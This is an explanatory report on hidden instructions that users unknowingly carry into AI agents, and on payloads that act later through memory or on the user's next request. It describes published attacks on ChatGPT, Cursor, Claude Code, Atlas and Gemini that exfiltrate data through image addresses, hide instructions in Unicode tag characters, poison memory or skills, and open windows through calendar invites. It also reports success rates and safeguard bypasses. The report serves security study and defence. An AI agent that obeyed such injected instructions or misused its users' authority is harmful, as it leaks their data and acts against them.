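# Hidden instructions that users carry into AI agents and that act later

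## What these attacks are and how a person carries them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act for a person, such as by sending email, writing files, running commands or placing orders. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction in material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or a document, and the model obeys it.

In one form of the attack, a person unknowingly gives an AI agent material that contains a hidden instruction or false information. The person might copy a passage from a web page, download a file or forward an email, which the agent later reads. The material is called the carrier, and the hidden instruction or false information is the payload. The payload may take effect as soon as the agent reads it, or it may do nothing for days, until the person asks the agent for something unrelated.

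### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces output by predicting what comes next. The software around the model rebuilds that sequence for each step. It typically puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) first, then the conversation with the user, then any material the task has brought in, such as search results, the text of a file, or notes from an earlier conversation. All of this must fit in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once.

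Developers try to keep the parts distinct by putting markers between them and training models to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than a fetched web page. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model likely to respect the distinction, while a security engineer would want a guarantee. Databases offer such a guarantee. A programmer can fix the structure of a query in advance and supply a customer's name separately, and the database will treat the name as a name even if the customer typed a command. In comments that ReversingLabs published, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo called the flaw in language models architectural, because instructions and data "share one channel, the context window".

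A model that ignored every instruction in its data would not be much use, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in the material they give it. A user who gives an agent a setup guide and asks it to configure a printer wants it to follow the guide. Whether an embedded instruction counts as an attack depends on how far its writer is entitled to direct the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as embedded instructions that influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content".

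### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. He types instructions into the chat box to make the model drop its restrictions or reveal its system prompt, usually in his own copy of the service. Researchers mostly assumed this kind of attack until *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection, in which the attacker takes no part in the conversation. He puts the instructions where an application is likely to fetch them, and the application passes them to the model while the model is working for someone else.

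The group tried this on Bing Chat (Microsoft's search assistant at the time), the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and its own chat applications with mock tools for search, email, an address book and memory. Injected text could steer the model in all of these settings, and in most cases its influence lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to remove a model's restrictions, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. The evidence is worked examples, without success rates. The mock tools returned prepared content, and injections into code were much less effective inside larger programs.

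Greshake and colleagues also listed ways to deliver a payload. An attacker can leave it on a page that a search will find, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mailbox. In another route, which they called user-driven, a person copies text containing the payload from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT.

Pasted text doesn't fully fit the definition of either direct or indirect injection. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines direct injection as the work of an adversary who is a user of the model, and indirect injection as text that arrives through "a separate data channel". The attacker wrote the pasted text, as in an indirect injection, but it enters through the chat box in a legitimate user's message, as in a direct one. An application that checks fetched pages but trusts its user's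 messages will trust the pasted text too. Downloaded files and forwarded emails are closer to indirect injection because the agent opens them as documents, though the user's request to open them gives them some legitimacy.

### A harmless example, stage by stage

Suppose a pickle company runs a recipe site and hides a line in a lentil soup recipe where visitors will not see it. In the line, the company tells any AI assistant that the household wants a jar of pickles with every grocery order. This line is a payload, and the company does not know who will pick it up.

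On a Monday, a visitor named Ines copies the recipe, including the invisible line, into a document where she keeps dinner ideas. She has carried the payload from a public website into her own files, and no AI system has been involved yet.

On Thursday Ines pastes the recipe into her shopping agent's chat window and asks it to adjust the quantities for six people. This is intake, the moment the payload first reaches the agent. The agent adjusts the quantities correctly. It also uses its feature for remembering preferences to save a note that the household likes pickles with its groceries. When Ines closes the window, the session (one bounded conversation or task) ends and the agent's working context is cleared, but the note remains saved.

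Eleven days later, Ines asks for her usual weekly groceries. The agent loads its notes, finds the one about pickles and adds a jar to the order. Her request is the trigger, the later event that makes the payload take effect.

Not every attack goes through all of these stages. If the line had asked for something that the agent could do on Thursday, the agent might have done it then and stored nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* describes a similar sequence of injection, storage, trigger and execution for attacks that do involve storage. That sequence starts when the payload enters the AI system through user input, a file upload or a request from another program, so it leaves out what Ines did on Monday.

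### Two different delays

The pickles took fourteen days to arrive, for two reasons. From Monday to Thursday, the payload was in a document the agent had not opened. From Thursday on, the agent had read the payload and held it in memory, but nothing had triggered it yet. Calling both periods "dormant" can obscure this difference.

A defender has different opportunities during the delay before intake and the delay after it. Before intake, the payload is still in its carrier in its original wording, so a check at the moment of reading may catch it. The agent's logs contain no trace of the payload because the agent hasn't read it yet. After intake, the carrier may be gone, and the agent may have rewritten the payload in its own words as a summary or a preference. A filter that examines incoming text on the day of the trigger will miss the payload, because the incoming text is an ordinary request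 for groceries.

Attackers have a reason to delay an instruction's effect until after the agent reads it, because some agents refuse to use certain tools during any turn in which untrusted text is present. MITRE notes that an instruction held back for a later interaction can get past this control. The delay can be as short as one message, which requires no memory feature because the text of a chat thread normally stays in the model's context.

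Longer delays depend on persistent state, which is whatever survives a session: memory, files, reusable skills (saved instructions for recurring tasks) and scheduled jobs. In a small 2023 demonstration, Greshake and colleagues gave their chat application a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the payload there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. This brought the payload back into the context, and its effect, a pirate accent, returned.

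Agents in everyday use now keep much more state than that. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks.) The attack began when a developer copied a code repository, let the agent help and approved its suggestion to install some missing packages. The payload then reached the agent's memory, its system prompt and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. It could keep shaping the agent's behaviour in other projects and after a restart. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The Cisco researcher who wrote the account for OWASP calls this the right fix for the path they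 had found, but does not say how many other agents still trust whatever they have stored.

### What the human link changes

When Ines pasted the recipe, it became part of her message. Models rightly give a user's message more weight than a fetched web page, because they work for the user. A control that restricts tools when untrusted text is present would probably not have activated, because a plain text box does not record which words the user typed and which she pasted.

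Ines had no reason to be suspicious, because the recipe looked normal and the agent's answer was correct. Many products ask users to approve risky actions, but this protects them only if a bad action looks different from a normal one. In Cisco's case, the attack went through a step that the developer approved. That step was installing missing packages, which developers do routinely.

The attack would also be hard to investigate afterwards. The log of the grocery session would show a request from Ines, a note from memory and an order. Unless the agent had stored where the note came from, nothing in that log would link it to the session eleven days earlier. If an investigator did find the earlier session, its log would show the recipe inside Ines's message, as if she had written it. The log wouldn't name the website, because that information was lost when she copied the text on Monday.

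Relying on a person is a disadvantage for the attacker, because someone has to pick up the right material, copy enough of it to include the payload, and give it to an agent with the tools the payload needs. How often people do all this is an empirical question, and the answer could determine whether these attacks are a serious threat.

### The confused deputy

The agent in such an attack is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority the outsider lacks. The pickle company cannot place orders on Ines's account, so it tricks her agent into placing one. The order passes every permission check because the agent is allowed to order groceries.

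Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agent security, uses the term in *Agentic Security* (2026) for a case with two agents. A developer's assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and the token leaks during a handover to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker can then ask the second agent to make a private repository public or delete it. Ines's agent needed no leaked token to serve the pickle company's purpose, because she had already given it the authority it used.

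In a carried attack, the person is arguably a deputy too. Ines has the authority to instruct her agent, and by pasting the recipe she lent that authority to the company.

Limits on access do not always help, because the misuse may stay within them. Wang and colleagues studied proactive agents, which decide for themselves when to offer help and what to suggest. They let an outside provider write only the text attached to its own product. The provider never saw the user's private information, but the agent had legitimate access to it, and the injected text led the agent to promote the product by appealing to that user's needs. Simulated users chose the product more often in all 18 pairings of test environment and user model. No real people took part, so the result is better evidence about the agents than about how customers would respond. Proactive agents also widen the range of possible triggers,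 since they may act on a stored note without waiting for a request.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify the attacks

The July 2026 release of ATLAS spreads the stages of a carried attack over several entries.

| ATLAS entry | What the definition covers | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Malicious text or media that the model takes in from a source such as a website or database | Intake |
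| Triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.002) | An injection that a user action or an event in the victim's environment sets off | Intake or trigger |
| Prompt infiltration via public-facing application (AML.T0093) | Text that an attacker places in email, shared documents or ticketing systems for an AI to read at some future time | Planting and the delay before intake |
| Delay execution of LLM instructions (AML.T0094) | Instructions for the model to follow at a later event, such as a keyword or the next interaction | Delay after intake |
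| Memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) | Changes to a model's memory that last across future chat sessions | Storage |
| Thread poisoning (AML.T0080.001) | Instructions in a chat thread that change behaviour for the rest of the thread | Storage within one thread |

"Triggered" is the entry easiest to misread. Under MITRE's definition, the malicious text "may already exist somewhere in the victim's environment" before the event, and the usual targets are agents activated by something like an incoming email or a new document. If that event causes the agent to read the text, the delay came before the agent read it. An instruction that the agent has already read, but that takes effect at a later event, belongs under delayed execution. The pickle note would count as memory poisoning and as delayed execution. It would also count as indirect injection if one ignores that Ines pasted the text herself.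 None of the six definitions treats the user's own copying or forwarding as a technique.

MITRE also grades the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Prompt injection as a whole and its direct form both have the highest grade, Realized. All six entries in the table are graded Demonstrated. MITRE last revised those six entries in May 2026.

OWASP's list for agents focuses more on what goes wrong in the agent than on the attacker's steps. OWASP (2025) published the current edition, for 2026, in December 2025. Its category ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers hidden text that steers an agent toward someone else's objectives. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an email that sits in a thread until the user asks Microsoft's Copilot for a summary. Copilot then sends earlier messages and attachments outside the organisation. ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, covers forged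 or misleading content in an agent's memory, in its context window or in the document stores it searches. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that such poisoning changed behaviour "long after the initial interaction", and they give an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as the example. The confused deputy comes under ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse.

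The list has no separate category for triggered injection. An attack whose only delay comes before intake tends to fall under ASI01, and one that relies on stored text under ASI06, but a single incident can easily belong to both.

OWASP keeps another list for applications that use language models in general. Its third version, from August 2026, again puts prompt injection first, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects what practitioners consider dangerous rather than how often attacks succeed.

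### Which stages the evidence can measure

Counts of hidden instructions on real websites and in real email can show that attackers are planting them, but seldom show whether an agent read or obeyed them.

In a disclosed demonstration, a researcher takes the payload from intake to the harmful action on one version of one product, which proves that the whole chain can work. The researcher plays both the attacker and the user, so the demonstration cannot show how often real people would carry the payload. Laboratory tests repeat the later stages many times to measure how often an agent stores a payload, how often a stored payload takes effect, and how often a filter catches it. Most of these tests start with the payload already in front of the agent or in its memory, so they don't measure how often people would carry it either.

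To measure how people carry hidden instructions, researchers have to put marked text into real documents, let people handle the documents as they work, and look for the text's effects in what comes back. Such a field test measures carrying and intake together and cannot easily separate them, because a document that leaves no effect may never have reached a model, or may have reached one that ignored the text. Provenance systems record where content came from and what it has passed through. Tests of these systems measure whether that record survives from one stage to the next, such as whether the recipe site's name would still be attached to the note about pickles after Ines had copied the text and the agent had summarised it.

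## Published demonstrations with copied text, downloaded files and forwarded email

### Copied text that a web page changes

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, software engineer Roman Samoilenko showed that a web page can change the text a visitor copies from it. Samoilenko tested the attack on the 14 March 2023 version of ChatGPT. When a visitor copies a passage, a script on the page adds a payload to the copied text. Once the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT and sends it, the payload instructs the model to end its answer with an image too small to notice and to include text from the chat in the image's web address. The chat page then requests the image, which sends that text to the attacker's server.

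ChatGPT needed no tools for this, because the page that displayed its answers loaded images automatically. The payload could also make ChatGPT add an image to every later answer. In Samoilenko's test, this sent each of the user's later questions to his server too, until the conversation ended.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins* that Samoilenko found the leak at the end of March 2023 and that he himself found it independently a few days later. It reached a wider audience on 14 April, when Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's report from his own blog.

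Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack was unreliable, though he gave no success rate. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so a payload that worked once might fail the next time. The result also depended on the topic of the earlier conversation, the wording of the user's next message and the payload's position in the text. He found it easy to extract the user's previous questions or code, but very difficult to extract passwords. If ChatGPT was responding slowly, the user might see the strange web address appear.

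Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes a journalist's test of the attack in mid-2023. He copied a sentence about raccoons from Samoilenko's demonstration site and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT added the attacker's link to its summary and to the answers that followed. When he tried the variant that leaks data through an image, ChatGPT refused and told him it was unsafe. Part of the attack that Samoilenko had demonstrated on one version of ChatGPT had stopped working within a few months.

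Samoilenko pointed out that an attacker could count how often people pasted such text, since the server would receive a request each time ChatGPT followed the payload's instructions. He did not publish a count.

He mainly advised users to look over copied text before sending it. This could have stopped his attack, because the payload was in ordinary, readable words. *Tom's Hardware* noted, however, that a reader might miss it in a long passage. An application can help by showing all of the pasted text before the user sends it. If it folds a long paste into a small box, the user has little chance of noticing the payload.

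### The image leak since 2023

Samoilenko also argued that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from putting images in its answers. Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI in early April 2023, but the company did not begin to close it until December. That month he could still demonstrate it on a volunteer. The next day, the web version of ChatGPT began using an OpenAI service to check whether an image's address was safe before loading it, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red.

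The check was a partial fix. Some images on Rehberger's own server still loaded, which was enough to leak small amounts of text slowly, and the iPhone app did not have the check. OpenAI did not publish its criteria for a safe address. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but called it "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

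Later reports suggest that the route never fully closed. Tenable (2025) reported getting around the check, and OpenAI had not resolved the problem when the advisory came out. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Permiso found that ChatGPT automatically loaded images from a web page it had just summarised (The Hacker News, 2026). The person in Permiso's test opened a page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it, which passed the page's text to the model without him copying anything. Loading an outside image is only one part of Samoilenko's leak, which also required the model to write private text into the image's address.

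### Characters that people cannot see

Reading over pasted text doesn't reveal instructions written in invisible characters. On 11 January 2024 (the date Cisco gives), the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted an example in which ordinary-looking pasted text made ChatGPT call its image generator, DALL-E. The text included tag characters, a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. Tag characters mirror the ordinary alphabet, but most programs don't display them. A person who copies the visible words also copies the invisible ones, which many models can read.

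Goodside showed that invisible text in a user's own message could make a model use a tool, though the result, an unwanted picture, was harmless. Embrace the Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, published a few days later, recommended that applications strip tag characters from both user input and model output.

Vendors adopted this defence unevenly. Candid.Technology, citing Ars Technica, reported that OpenAI's web app stopped processing the characters while its developer API continued to accept them for some time. In late September 2024, Microsoft began stripping them from text that users typed or pasted into Copilot. A year later, the security company FireTail tested six assistants. Cyber Security News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

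FireTail reported its findings to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google said it would take no action. Google did not consider this a security bug because the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something), according to a reply quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. That is a weak reason to dismiss the problem when a person's unwitting help is part of the attack. One of FireTail's examples, described by the researcher vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, used a calendar invitation that looked normal to the person who opened it but contained extra text for Gemini to read. Nobody had to copy or forward the invitation, so this example shows what the characters can do after they arrive, but not how users carry them in.

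Removing tag characters does little harm, because ordinary text rarely contains them. When Microsoft (2026) searched email for these characters, its first detection rule repeatedly matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use them. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers running tests. Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters from email before an AI system reads it.

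In February 2026 the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 messages one day to more than 1.3 million the next because of loan-themed phishing. The senders had put invisible tag characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words, and the messages that Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI systems. A count of messages with invisible characters can therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks on agents.

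### Pasting in AI browsers

OpenAI's Atlas, released in October 2025, is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Its address bar accepts both web addresses and requests to the agent. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) demonstrates an attack that hides an instruction in text that looks like a link but is not a valid address. The user copies the text, perhaps with a "copy link" button on a web page, and pastes it into the bar. Atlas cannot open it as an address, so it treats the whole text as a request from the user.

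In the demonstration, the agent opened the website of NeuralTrust, the security company that published the report. Jordà also suggested, only as a scenario, that such text could direct the agent to delete files from the user's Google Drive. NeuralTrust published the flaw the day it found it and recorded no reply from OpenAI, so its report does not show whether or when OpenAI fixed it.

Jordà's main recommendation was to make the user choose between visiting an address and asking the agent, so that the bar never switches between them by itself. He also proposed treating text in the bar as untrusted and asking for confirmation before the agent uses tools. This would protect users even from pasted text that they have read but misunderstood. It would not cover links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, because the user never pastes anything.

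Another Atlas demonstration reversed the order, with the agent picking up the payload and the user carrying it onward. A web page can have a button that puts a malicious link on the clipboard, Fortune (2025) reported in October. If the agent clicks the button, the link replaces whatever the user had copied. The user may later paste it without looking and land on a site that steals passwords. Pliny, the hacker who demonstrated this, wrote in a post quoted by Android Authority that the agent never sees the text that the button copies. Training the model to recognise malicious instructions does not help, because the link does not enter the model's context.

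By December 2025 OpenAI had said that some attack methods against AI browsers would probably persist, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was commenting on prompt injection in general and did not say whether either of these demonstrations still worked.

### Documents and software projects

A person can also carry a payload inside a file without reading or copying its text. In 2023 Kai Greshake, one of the researchers who first described indirect injection, made a web tool that adds invisible praise to a PDF CV. The *Tom's Hardware* journalist uploaded one of these CVs to a service that ChatGPT could read, then asked ChatGPT whether to hire the candidate. It repeated the hidden praise and said the candidate seemed "like a strong hire". A field test at an academic conference later used hidden text in PDFs.

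Software projects are a more dangerous carrier, because coding agents can run commands. Schulz, Yeung and Bonner (2025), in *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*, hid instructions in a project's readme, the file that explains what a project does and how to set it up. The three work for HiddenLayer, which sells software to block such attacks. A developer looked at the project on GitHub, where the instructions were not visible, and asked the coding agent Cursor to download it and set it up. Cursor read the readme, searched the developer's files for access keys and sent one to the researchers' server. The command it used was on the developer's list of blocked commands, but a flaw in Cursor allowed the hidden instructions to bypass the list.

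This attack worked best in Auto-Run, a mode in which Cursor runs commands without asking. Auto-Run is off by default, so the researchers built another attack that did not need it. The second attack combined a file-reading tool with a diagram-drawing tool, neither of which required the user's permission, to obtain the private keys that the developer used to log in to other computers. It sent the keys out in the address of an image, as Samoilenko's attack had done with chat text two years earlier. Cursor released patches in version 1.3, and HiddenLayer coordinated publication of its report with the company.

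HiddenLayer's next report, *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025), described a payload that could spread. The text hidden in a project's readme was written to look like a software licence that had to appear in every file. When a user asked Cursor to create a new project from the one containing that readme, Cursor added a harmless line of code, as the payload directed, and wrote a new readme that contained the hidden licence. If the user shared the new project, a colleague's coding agent might copy the payload again. The colleague would have even less reason to be suspicious, because the file would come from someone they know.

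Yeung demonstrated only the first copy and did not follow the payload from person to person. He found that three other coding agents, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied it into new files, but he gave no success rates, version numbers or vendor replies. The attack was much less effective when an agent's interface showed the added text to the user. It also tended to change many files at once, so a developer who reviews changes before accepting them has a good chance of spotting it.

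### Skill files

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. A readme is at least partly description, which an agent can treat as data, but users install a skill because they want the agent to follow its instructions. A filter that looks for instructions where they don't belong is therefore little use against a malicious skill. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description from the start of a session, but opens the full instructions only when it decides they are relevant to a task, so a payload in them can stay on the user's computer for a long time before the agent reads it.

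In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents obey payloads in skills. They inserted 30 plainly harmful instructions and 41 ambiguous ones into 23 skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments. The harmful instructions included deleting the user's files or locking them for ransom. One ambiguous instruction was to back up every edited document to a particular server, which is sensible if the server belongs to the user's company but theft if it belongs to an attacker.

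The researchers combined these instructions with ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases. For the ambiguous instructions, they ran each case with no policy, with a policy that forbade the action, and with a policy that authorised it. Each agent worked in an isolated container. A separate model then examined the agent's output, files and command history to decide whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the inserted instruction.

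The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the inserted instruction, for the eight models with results in every condition.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Ambiguous, no policy | Ambiguous, forbidden | Ambiguous, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
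| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 |

Forbidding the action reduced the rate for all eight models, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried it out in more than half of the runs. A high number is good in the last column, because the agent had permission. Opus 4.5 almost always refused anyway, and in some runs it identified the authorising policy as part of an attack. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates for harmful and forbidden instructions, but this may be partly because it did less of the work. When there was no policy, it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5.

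An attacker who can publish several versions of a skill has better odds than these single runs suggest. When Schmotz and colleagues tried five variations of each harmful instruction, at least one succeeded for 83.3% of the instructions on Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% on Opus 4.5. The instruction's position in the file had a large effect on success, while the user's request had little. Attacks also worked more often when the harmful part was in a script that the skill told the agent to run. For ambiguous instructions, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with plain text. In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it first.

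These success rates were measured after installation, so they do not include the chance that a user would find and install a poisoned skill. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. On the other hand, a determined attacker might tailor the instructions to each model, which the researchers did not do.

*SkillHarm*, a larger benchmark from June 2026 with 879 attack samples, still found success rates of up to 86.3%. In one group of attacks, the skill does nothing harmful when the agent first uses it but changes its own stored files, then causes harm when the agent uses it again. These attacks succeeded up to 69.3% of the time. Many of the failed attacks failed because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, so they are poor evidence that it would have resisted.

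### Reviewing a skill before installation

Anthropic's documentation, quoted in ramimac's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, recommends using skills only from trusted sources. Rehberger showed in February 2026 that reading a skill is not always enough to check it. In Embrace the Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, he added an instruction to a skill about security practices from OpenAI's own collection, using tag characters that a reviewer would not have seen. When he used the altered skill in Claude Code, which he had set to run commands without asking for approval, the agent followed the instruction and ran a command that fetched code from his server.

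When Rehberger repeated the test about a week later, on 10 February, Claude Code now consistently detected the invisible characters and refused, though he could not tell whether Anthropic had introduced a lasting fix. A check of Anthropic's claude.ai at about the same time found no such protection for skills. A vendor has to apply the defence in every product that reads the file. Rehberger also scanned OpenAI's skills and a large public collection for the agent OpenClaw. He found some invisible characters, mostly from emojis and test files for security scanners, but no hidden instructions.

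Another option is to have a model review the skill. Schmotz and colleagues asked seven models whether they would recommend each skill. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills, but they also approved between 4.4% (Opus 4.5) and 35.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the poisoned ones. Two of the stricter reviewers, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, rejected every skill even when a policy authorised the inserted instruction. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that detection tools fail on attacks that combine code with written instructions, which suggests that a reviewer needs to read the scripts and the text together.

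Because some poisoned skills will pass any of these reviews, Schmotz and colleagues recommend limiting what an installed skill can do. A skill for formatting slides should not give an agent access to the user's passwords, and sending a file to an outside server should require separate authorisation.

### Forwarded email

None of these researchers tested a payload in an email that a person forwards to an agent. Embrace the Red's January 2024 post describes forwarding as a way for hidden instructions to exploit human approval, but includes no test of it. The closest demonstrations, such as FireTail's calendar invitation, deliver the payload directly to the victim's account, so no one has to forward it.

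The person who forwards an email could help or hinder an attack. Someone who forwards a supplier's email to an assistant may lend it some authority, as Ines did when she pasted the recipe. If a colleague forwards the email first, it arrives from a familiar name. But Yeung argues that Morris II, an earlier demonstration of an attack that spread between email agents, had a very high success rate in theory and fell short in practice because people usually check the emails that an agent proposes to send.

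Forwarding might also remove some payloads, if an email program changes the formatting or the forwarder quotes only part of the message. Invisible characters can survive at least some forwarding, since Microsoft's matches included messages that researchers had forwarded. A proper test would record what remains of the payload after forwarding, whether the agent treats it as the forwarder's own request, and how often people forward such emails.

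## Published demonstrations of instructions that wait for the user's next request

Like some other agents, Google's assistant Gemini refused to use sensitive tools, such as those that open private documents or save memories, in a turn that brought in untrusted text. (A turn is one user message and the assistant's answer.) Gemini treated the user's next message as new consent and could then use the tools again.

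An attacker's text that remains in the conversation can tell the model to act after the user's next message, and the model may then act as though the user had just asked it to. Johann Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. It makes the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and the user's own words trigger the action. In several of the demonstrations, the user does not carry the attacker's text to the agent, because it arrives in an email or an invitation.

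### Rehberger's two Gemini disclosures

Rehberger found the gap in November 2023 while testing Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, and described it in 2024 in Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*. Text injected through an image could make the assistant look up flights, hotels and YouTube videos, but could not make it use the Workspace extension, which reads the user's email and documents, in the same turn. Rehberger then wrote a test email with an instruction for the following turn. After Gemini retrieved the email, his next request caused it to search his Google Drive for a particular document and bring the contents into the chat.

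Only the user could see the document there, so the harm was small. Google had already stopped Gemini from leaking chat text through image addresses, the method Samoilenko had used against ChatGPT. Rehberger warned that the technique would be much more serious if someone found another way to get data out, or if Google gave Gemini tools that could write as well as read. He had reported it to Google in November 2023. Google confirmed it was tracking the issue, but he did not know how it planned to respond.

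Google later gave paying Gemini users a long-term memory, which Gemini writes to with a tool. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, describes how Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Gemini appeared to block the memory tool while it read the document, as it had blocked the Workspace extension. But when Rehberger replied to the summary, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old.

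This attack has two delays after intake. The first lasts one message and must end within the same chat. The second can last for months because the false entry stays available in later sessions until the user deletes it.

Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, though it did not rule out a fix. The likelihood rating is defensible because the user has to open the attacker's document and continue the same chat. They also have to miss the planted instruction, which was visible in Gemini's summary, and an on-screen notice that Gemini had saved a memory. Rehberger thought that getting a user to continue a conversation was probably not difficult, and that longer answers would make planted text harder to spot. One demonstration can't show how often all this would happen. The low impact rating is less convincing, because a false memory can affect any later answer that draws on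 it. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask before saving a memory and require confirmation for every sensitive tool once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

### Calendar invitations that control a house

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used the same delay to reach tools that act outside the chat. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They put payloads in calendar invitation titles and email subject lines. Under one Google Calendar setting, an invitation from a stranger appears in the calendar before the user responds. The payload reached Gemini when the user asked about upcoming events.

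Gemini used separate agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home (Google's system for controlling household devices), and one model coordinated them. The calendar agent could not start the home agent directly, but its output, including the payload, went back to the coordinating model. After the user's next reply, the coordinating model started the home agent, which opened the windows.

Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant tells the user in one conversation, and long-term memory poisoning changes what it stores. In tool misuse, the agent that read the payload misuses its own tools. Automatic agent invocation brings in a different agent, and automatic app invocation starts another app on an Android phone. The table gives their risk ratings without defences and with a set of defences they proposed.

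| Class | Scenario | Risk without defences | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive content | High | Low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
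| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Turning on a boiler | High | Low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic app invocation | Finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Medium |
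| Automatic app invocation | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Stealing email data | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 threats as demonstrated, but the evidence is uneven. They took the memory scenario from Rehberger's work and did not repeat it. They did not build the worm, but argued that an attacker could create one from the email theft they had shown. For phishing, they pointed out that a link in their spam demonstration could instead lead to a site that collects passwords. They also reported that 73% of the threats rated high or above, but the figure is 71%, or 10 of the 14 threats on their list.

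The ratings combine impact with likelihood. Impact reflects the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, skill, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. These attacks needed a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's email address and less than a day's work, so almost all of them counted as "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini obeyed the payload or how often anyone would try such an attack. The researchers ran every attack on their own accounts and gave no success rates. The ratings show that the attacks were easy to attempt, but they are weak evidence of how many users would suffer one.

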